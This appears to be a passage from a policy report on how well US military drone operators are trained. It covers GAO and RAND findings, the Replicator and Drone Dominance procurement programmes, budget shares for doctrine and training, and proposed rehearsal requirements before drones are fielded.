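GAO warned that the seven units behind the 35 per cent figure did not represent the whole Air Force. A commander had also excused three of the units from training for four of the missions, citing shortages of pilots and other resources. The figure therefore shows how prepared the pilots were, but it is not a fair measure of their diligence.

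An Army review graded units that fly the Shadow, a mid-sized surveillance drone, by the hours they had flown for training, and units at home did worse than deployed ones. Of the 65 units that were not deployed, 61 fell into the two lowest grades. They averaged 150 hours, but a unit needed 340 to rise above those grades and more than 440 to reach the top one. Of 13 deployed units, 11 were in the top grade and the other two were in the second-highest. Many crews may have caught up on their hours only after they reached a war zone.

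The Army ordered the review to find out whether poor training was contributing to drone accidents in combat. GAO reported the findings without checking the Army's methods, and flying hours are only a rough measure of skill. But pilots' accounts matched the findings. One pilot had flown 36 training hours in three years, half of what the Army required. Officials also admitted that they had listed units as available for deployment and later learned that many of the pilots had not finished training.

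Some of this has improved. Since May 2016 the Army has reviewed the readiness of its aviation units, including drone units, every month, according to GAO. The Army also lets fewer underqualified pilots train as instructors. It waived at least one entry requirement for 39 per cent of pilots entering instructor training between October 2012 and February 2015, but for only about 4 per cent in 2022. These changes are useful, but the waiver figures don't measure how many operators now complete their training. None of GAO's three recommendations concerned the Air Force's completion rates, so its follow-up reports don't cover them.

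The remaining recommendation was for the services to coordinate drone training. The Pentagon accepted it in 2015 and had a draft strategy by 2016, but never issued it. In March 2025 it withdrew its agreement, arguing that each service is responsible for its own training and that drones have become too varied for a single strategy. GAO replied that the Pentagon could issue several documents, and that the defense secretary could still encourage the services to work together. The variety of drones is a fair reason for separate flying courses, but a weaker one for separate lessons on automation bias, which affects people in every service.

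### RAND's findings on Army brigades

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the American military, reached similarly critical conclusions about small drones in a five-part study, an overview of which it released on 8 April 2025. The researchers interviewed Army and private-sector experts and reviewed existing writing on drones in Ukraine, according to *Army Behind Curve on Drones*, an article from the National Guard Association of the United States. The XVIII Airborne Corps commissioned the study, according to the trade site C-UAS Hub.

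RAND concluded that most Army brigades were "inadequately trained or not trained at all" on almost all the collective tasks involved in using small drones and defending against them. Few units went beyond basic flying or planned how drones would work with the rest of the force. RAND also judged that the Army's 2023 training system produced too few qualified operators and too few experts, and that larger deliveries of drones would overwhelm it.

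Neither article gives the number of people interviewed or brigades covered, so "most brigades" may rest on experts' impressions instead of a count. RAND reports that soldiers avoid hard training because they fear having to pay for a lost drone. Interviews are a good way to discover problems like this, but a poor way to measure how well a brigade performs. The finding about most brigades is worth taking seriously as a warning, but it is weaker evidence than GAO's completion records.

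Many brigades had nobody at their home base to play an enemy with drones, so they first met a realistic drone threat at one of the Army's large training centres. Even at the National Training Center, a visiting unit may borrow only up to six handheld jammers and six replicas to share across its brigade, according to the U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aerial Systems (C-UAS) Training and Implementation at the National Training Center*. A brigade has several thousand soldiers, so most would never handle one.

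### More recruits, more lessons

Drone instruction has spread quickly since RAND did its research. DefenseScoop reports that the Army and Marine Corps plan to buy at least a million small drones between them over several years. New Marine infantry officers now learn to use first-person-view drones, and the school that all new Marine officers attend teaches drone reconnaissance and strikes. The Army has extended its drone courses to engineers, military police and chemical defence specialists. Air Force recruits have learned about the threat drones pose to air bases since July 2025, but don't operate them.

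Support troops are also learning about drones. *Eyes in the sky* (Starr, 2026) describes dozens of Army Reserve soldiers, from a public affairs detachment and a supply battalion, learning in a classroom to recognise and report drones. These skills could help them survive and are quick to teach. But they don't prepare anyone to supervise an armed drone, so a force should not count these soldiers as trained operators.

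The new courses deal most directly with RAND's complaint about numbers, but training 10,000 operators in five-day classes of 30 would take 334 classes. One team teaching 40 classes a year would need more than eight years. The class at Fort Leonard Wood borrowed its instructors from the 82nd Airborne Division, whose team had never before trained soldiers from outside the XVIII Airborne Corps. More instructors would solve the problem of scale, provided the Army doesn't lower its standards to get them, as it did with its larger drones a decade ago.

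RAND's more serious complaint was about collective training, which individual lessons do less to improve. Every soldier in a brigade could finish the ten-hour course without the brigade ever practising together. Some brigades are working on this. According to Small Wars Journal's *Drone Dominance in Contact* (2025), the 2nd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division has made small drones part of its collective and pre-deployment training and has formed a new reconnaissance company to replace units the Army disbanded.

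No later public study appears to have repeated RAND's assessment, so it is hard to say how much brigades have improved. A later RAND paper, *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), still lists training among the areas where the Pentagon must make coordinated changes. It also lists doctrine, organisation, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy, which suggests that more courses alone won't be enough.

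## Is rehearsal neglected in procurement and doctrine, and why?

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, still the latest public version, requires each service to certify its drone operators' training and review it periodically. Any neglect must therefore come from weak enforcement, or from how the Pentagon buys drones, pays for training and writes doctrine.

### A duty that each service checks for itself

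Before most autonomous weapons enter operational use, three senior officials from outside the service must also verify that adequate training is "available, periodically reviewed, and used". A course that exists only on paper would therefore fail. However, the Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review if they have no autonomous mode. The service that wants the drone then decides for itself whether its operators are ready.

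If there is an urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can also waive the review of an autonomous weapon at a senior official's request. Like the exemption, the waiver removes the approvals and the outside verification of training that goes with them, but the service must still certify its operators.

The exemption is sensible because three senior Pentagon officials could not examine every small drone a service wants to buy, and because a person selects each target for a semi-autonomous drone. But a rule that relies on the operator's judgment makes it more important to check the operator's training.

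Lawyers must still review the weapon, and officials must record why it is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. That record covers how the service intends to use the weapon, so it need not mention the crews. Operational testers might notice poor training, since American law requires field tests to show whether a weapon suits "typical military users". But *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the testing office's staff and 80 per cent to its budget. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Even before the cuts, the office oversaw only major programmes and others it selected, so a cheap drone could easily fall outside its oversight.

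### A $54.6 billion request

David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, and Isaac Flanagan, a tech entrepreneur, argue that the Pentagon plans to spend too little on doctrine and training for autonomous warfare. In an April 2026 article for The Hill, preserved in QOSHE's copy of *The Pentagon could be about to make a $55 billion mistake* (2026), they applaud the size of the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group but fear that it will waste much of the money. By their count, less than 2 per cent would go to doctrine and integration, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026). They want Congress to reserve at least 5 per cent for doctrine, training and force design, which means deciding what units to have and who should be in them.

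Two per cent of the request is about $1.1 billion, and 5 per cent is about $2.7 billion. Small Wars Journal puts the increase over the previous year at 24,000 per cent, which implies an earlier budget of roughly $227 million. If the true share is close to 2 per cent, the Pentagon would be spending nearly five times as much on doctrine and integration as it previously spent on the whole effort. That may still be too little for the number of drones the rest of the request would buy.

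The percentage also depends on which spending is counted. TechRepublic's *New Pentagon Plan Would Pour $54B Into Drones, AI Combat Systems* (2026) describes the same 2 per cent as money for doctrine and training, not integration. The proposed 5 per cent floor also covers force design, so its broader definition may explain part of the gap between the two figures. The services also pay many instructors, range staff and trainees from their own budgets, and that money would not appear in this group's request. Until somebody matches the 2 per cent to budget lines, it is better treated as an informed estimate of how one fund is divided than as a measure of all Pentagon spending on drone training.

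Petraeus joined the investment firm KKR in 2013, and either he or Flanagan may have a financial interest in how the Pentagon spends the money. That is a reason to check their figure, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

Their argument rests mainly on the Predator, which the United States flew over Iraq and Afghanistan. Each Predator needed about 150 support people, and the Air Force took years to build the training and organisation it required. They write that a drone without trained operators, leaders and a plan for using it is "an asset on a spreadsheet". The comparison is convincing for large drones. A soldier with a disposable quadcopter doesn't need that much support, but a brigade with a thousand quadcopters still needs people who can repair them, share out the radio frequencies and decide who may approve an attack.

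### Targets that count machines

One possible cause of neglect is that the Pentagon sets targets for the number of drones delivered but not for the number of crews ready to use them. In 2023 it launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine.

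Steckler found that Replicator came with no changes to doctrine or organisation, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them. Petraeus and Flanagan make the same criticism in a Foreign Affairs essay, reposted as *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, writing that the programme "focused on hardware procurement" (quoted by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya). A manager could have met Replicator's public target without showing that any unit could fight with the drones.

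The Pentagon's current programme, Drone Dominance, has a bigger target of more than 340,000 one-way attack drones by January 2028. It is spending $1.1 billion on them, an average of about $3,200 each. In an opinion article for The Washington Times (2026), Andy Yakulis, who runs the drone training company Vector, asks who will fly them. By June 2026 the Marine Corps had certified 32 attack drone operators, 5 instructors and 18 payload specialists through early competitions. Yakulis thinks American forces need tens of thousands of operators.

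The purchase alone does not justify his estimate, because a one-way drone is closer to ammunition than to an aircraft with its own pilot. By his figures, Ukraine aims to make 8 million first-person-view drones this year for nearly 90,000 operators, or about 89 each. At that rate, 340,000 drones would supply roughly 3,800 operators for a year. A force preparing for a long war would want more operators than that, and they would use up some of the drones in training. But 32 is far too few, even allowing that it covers only one service's early efforts.

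Delivery targets plausibly crowd out training, and Replicator fits that pattern. But proving it would require comparing Replicator with a similar programme whose managers also had a target for trained crews.

### Separate budgets and late simulators

The Pentagon generally pays for weapons from one kind of account and for exercises, fuel and instructors from others. A manager who saves money on drones therefore can't simply spend it on better training. This could lead to neglect of rehearsal, but that remains conjecture without a documented case in which drone training was underfunded for this reason.

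Replicator is a possible example of how rehearsal might come to be neglected. The programme had no budget line of its own and relied on the services' money. Two offices shared responsibility for buying the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and the other for the munition. Each organisation involved could easily have assumed that another was paying for training, though Steckler doesn't report that this happened.

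*Scaling the Swarm* (Giannoni, Prevete and Long, 2025), a thesis by three serving officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, recommends buying small drones as fast as possible, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them. The officers accept that this would probably mean going without advanced testing or money for operations and support. They argue that a large order would persuade manufacturers to expand and give soldiers drones to learn with. They also propose many improvements to training, but a unit might receive its drones long before the instructors and spare parts.

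Simulators that are delivered late could do similar harm. The Army control stations whose training software lagged behind the drone's software are only a partial example, because those simulators fell behind after delivery. Any claim about how widespread late delivery is would again be conjecture. Late delivery would matter most for large drones, because a unit can practise by flying a real $3,200 drone if it has somewhere to fly it.

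### Courses and doctrine that fall behind

The evidence that courses fall behind the drones is stronger. Giannoni and colleagues found that by late 2025 the Army still had not updated its 2013 training circular for small drones. The Army often required the same certification for a hand-held quadcopter as for the much larger Shadow, so soldiers could spend hours on airspace procedures they would seldom need. The course for the Army's "master trainers" neglected how to use small drones in combat.

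That course also certified too few soldiers, only 90 in the 2022 financial year, when the Army needed 112 a year. Only 128 soldiers in the 82nd Airborne Division, about 1 per cent, were certified to fly the small Raven drone. The Army has added other courses since then, so these figures are better evidence of how slowly the official standard changed than of how many soldiers can fly drones today.

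Software can change faster still. According to Hvylya, Petraeus and Flanagan contrast Ukrainian drone units, which update their software every two weeks, with NATO, which takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine, long enough for a Ukrainian unit to install between 32 and 43 updates. The contrast exaggerates the problem, because most doctrine shouldn't change with every update. A lesson on which lorries the software mistakes for launchers might be out of date after one update, but a rule that operators must look for civilians before approving an attack would still apply after all 43.

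The directive requires engineers to check that each software change made after a weapon's first operational test has not weakened critical safety features, but it only requires the services to review training "periodically". The services could link training to software changes by requiring whoever approves an update to name the lessons it makes obsolete, and by telling operators about those lessons before they next fly.

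Replicator is the main example of drones arriving before doctrine. Steckler also recounts a defense official's story about a warship captain who, while fighting Houthi forces near Yemen in 2024, postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler blames the lack of doctrine and training, but the captain may simply have been prudent not to install unfamiliar software during a battle.

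Writing the plan first doesn't guarantee success either. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which were supposed to find targets for them. The Shadow took too long to launch, couldn't fly in weather the Apache could handle, and took attention from crews who were already busy. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war, but the Army kept the pairing until 2025.

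Steckler served in one of the squadrons involved, which the Army named the top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the concept. These units practised it hard but had few ways to tell senior officers that the concept wasn't working. Without such feedback, a force can spend years rehearsing a bad plan. The results of rehearsal have to be able to change the plan, and sometimes to end the programme.

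### Ranges, airspace and radio frequencies

Limits on where and when units may fly are the best-documented cause of neglected rehearsal. The Defense Innovation Board, an outside panel that advises the Pentagon, interviewed more than 150 people for a 2024 report on fielding drones in large numbers. The report described an Army company that was assigned to test drones but could not fly several at once, so its soldiers had no live practice in supervising more than one at a time. The company also had limited flying hours on the drones available and could not train at all on expendable ones.

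The Board attributed much of the trouble to base commanders and ground-unit leaders, and less to civil aviation rules. It found only one case in the United States of sufficient access for test flights, and that depended on someone in industry knowing people at a private airfield.

Live rehearsals are difficult to arrange at short notice because units must request radio frequencies and airspace well ahead. Giannoni and colleagues report that a unit must request frequencies 45 days in advance, and that requests for new or unusual airspace can take 90 days. An Army company usually plans its training in eight-week cycles, so the frequency request takes up most of a cycle and the airspace request can take over a month longer than the cycle itself. Individual bases may also limit the number of drones in the air or ban night flights.

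Many of these rules followed accidents, and a drone in the path of a helicopter can kill everyone on board. But a small drone flying low over an empty field doesn't need the same notice as an unusual use of airspace. The thesis suggests permanent drone zones, protected frequencies, and a phone number that units could call before flying below a set height. The flight could go ahead if neither the range staff nor air traffic control objected.

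Soldiers also need to be able to lose drones in training. RAND found that fear of having to pay for lost drones discouraged hard training. Both the Board and the thesis would treat at least some small drones as supplies that units expect to use up, like artillery shells. This would increase spending on drones, but it would remove a reason to leave them unused.

### Signs that the Pentagon counts training

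The Pentagon has begun to recognise the problem. Pete Hegseth's memorandum of September 2026 includes almost exactly the principle Petraeus and Flanagan want, that delivery without trained operators is not success. But the memorandum applies to anti-drone weapons, and it mostly pushes for speed. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish their reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and anyone who waits more than 30 days for an approval must notify the secretary's front office. The published account includes no comparable deadline for training.

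Two of the memorandum's measures could still help units practise. Officials must look for ways to speed up access to radio frequencies for anti-drone systems, and the Pentagon is developing software called Project Spectrum Strike to automate frequency sharing. If the software works for anti-drone weapons, it might also shorten the 45-day wait for drones.

Drone Dominance also gives some attention to users. Judges assessed ease of use, among other qualities, in the first phase, which a Ukrainian company and its British partner won with 99.3 points out of 100. A drone that is easier to use should leave more time for practising decisions, but a high score is only indirect evidence about supervision because it doesn't show that crews can recognise a false target. Separately, the Marine Corps set up six drone courses and eight certifications in December 2025, before most of the new drones were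 due.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could bring training and purchasing closer together. Vincent reports that Project Agincourt, the team creating it, aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap drones, adapt quickly and deliver "persistent combat power". The mission does not explicitly include training, although "adaptation" could cover much of it.

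Other parts of the plan are more explicit. The National Law Review names a joint task force on autonomous warfare as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. It also reports that the Army ordered more career fields for drone and robotics specialists on 1 October 2026. Section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with dedicated careers, a budget line and authority over operational tests, but it may not become law.

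A single command could make one commander answerable for both drones and crews. It could also weaken checks on readiness, because officers under pressure to deploy a drone might be the ones judging whether its operators were ready. The services seem likely to keep most of the money for buying drones, so the old division between equipment and training may survive. The command is still only a plan, so there is no evidence yet on whether it would lead units to rehearse more or better.

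### Fielding first and learning by use

The strongest reply to the critics is that soldiers can't rehearse with drones they don't have. The Defense Innovation Board wants soldiers to get drones "early and often" and wants their complaints to shape the next version. It also wants much faster work on doctrine and training. On one cold-weather exercise described by Giannoni and colleagues, ice formed on some drones' rotor blades and the cold drained their batteries, neither of which had happened in Hawaii or Louisiana. People writing doctrine without that early use might have missed both problems. If a war begins while the drones are still waiting for approval, the delay can also kill people.

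Ukraine, the main example, has cut the time for testing and approving uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the risk of equipment failing at the front, the soldier answered, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." When drones are cheap and come from several suppliers, this can be a good way to find out what works.

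But Ukraine has not economised on training people to the same extent. The table combines figures from Steckler, The Washington Times and Hvylya.

| | United States | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 32 Marine attack drone operators certified by June 2026, with no total for all services | More than 50,000 drone pilots trained in 2025 |
| Training | Three weeks on the Army's advanced course, held six times a year; two to fifteen days on Marine courses | More than 30 centres, and about three months before a first-person-view pilot is minimally effective |
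| Approval of new systems | Six years from first flight to clearance for one naval drone helicopter | As little as two weeks |
| Pace of change | 15 to 20 months to revise doctrine, for NATO as a whole | Two weeks between software updates |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a naval helicopter needs more testing than a small quadcopter and Ukraine is fighting for its survival. Still, Ukraine's experience gives little support for fielding drones without training. Ukraine shortened its approval process for drones, but it also trained operators on a much larger scale than American forces have.

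Ukraine also trained its pilots first when the aircraft was too valuable to lose. They began preparing for American F-16s soon after the United States agreed in May 2023 to send them, more than a year before the first jets arrived. Ukraine still needed several more months to fly the jets consistently, and it had crashes linked to pilot error during that time.

Learning by use works best when failures are obvious and do little harm. A crew can tell that something is wrong when its drone falls into a field. But if the drone destroys the wrong lorry, the strike may look like a success on the screen despite the harm to the people inside. Steckler thinks Ukraine's approach suits cheap drones that people largely control, but that full autonomy makes failures more serious.

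Suppose a fault in the recognition software makes one attack in 200 hit the wrong vehicle. A force that uses 10,000 of these drones in combat would expect about 50 wrongful attacks. If it first ran 100 practice attacks on dummy targets, it would have only a 39 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. With 600 practice attacks, the chance would rise to 95 per cent. Even if every practice attack destroyed a drone, replacing all 600 at Drone Dominance's average price would cost about $1.9 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the programme's budget.

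The practice would have to include the conditions that cause the fault, so it can't replace learning from combat. But the two sides of the argument are easier to reconcile than they appear, because the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. So a service could hand out drones early for practice, as the Board wants, and still require crews to pass a rehearsal before using them in combat.

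### Which remedies would help

A protected training fund is the simplest remedy to write into law. Raising the share from 2 to 5 per cent of the full $54.6 billion would provide about $1.6 billion more, which exceeds the entire Drone Dominance budget. It could pay for instructors, spare drones and better simulators. But the money would not shorten the wait for airspace, and a service could spend it on conferences and consultants and still meet the target. Congress would need to specify a result, such as the number of crews able to pass a realistic rehearsal.

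Requiring a rehearsal before fielding would address the lack of an outside check more directly. An ordinary crew would have to handle lost links, jamming and false targets, using the software version it would take into combat. Somebody outside the drone's programme would choose the scenarios. The rehearsal would need to be longer for a drone that recommends targets than for a hand-flown one, which might need only a short rehearsal.

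Such a rule would delay some drones by weeks and require evaluators, though the Pentagon's testing office has lost most of its staff. In an emergency, a service could field the drone first and complete the rehearsal by a fixed date. That would be safer than an open-ended waiver, though commanders in a long war would probably ask for repeated extensions.

Operators could also help to choose the drones. Replicator's managers left the choice to a committee of officers from the services, who Steckler warns may have lacked important technical expertise. Operators know which controls fail in the rain, but the committee also needs engineers, because operators may not know whether a manufacturer can fix its software. Operators also need to be able to report problems safely. The Defense Innovation Board found that companies passed feedback on drones to their brigades only informally, and the Apache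 crews' experience shows how long the Army can persist with a drone that its own units leave behind.

Petraeus and Flanagan propose that the Pentagon report regularly on how quickly lessons from operations reach doctrine, training and procurement. Such reports would expose a training circular that nobody had revised for twelve years. But they would be incomplete if they measured only speed, because a force can quickly adopt the wrong lesson. Congress would learn more from the share of operators who had recently passed a rehearsal with the current software, and from how often those operators wrongly approved or rejected.

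Publishing those rates for each drone could show an enemy which units to deceive. The Pentagon could give Congress the details in secret and publish only totals for each service. A service might make the rehearsal easier if it knew the totals would affect its budget, so auditors would need to retest a random sample of crews with scenarios the crews had not seen.
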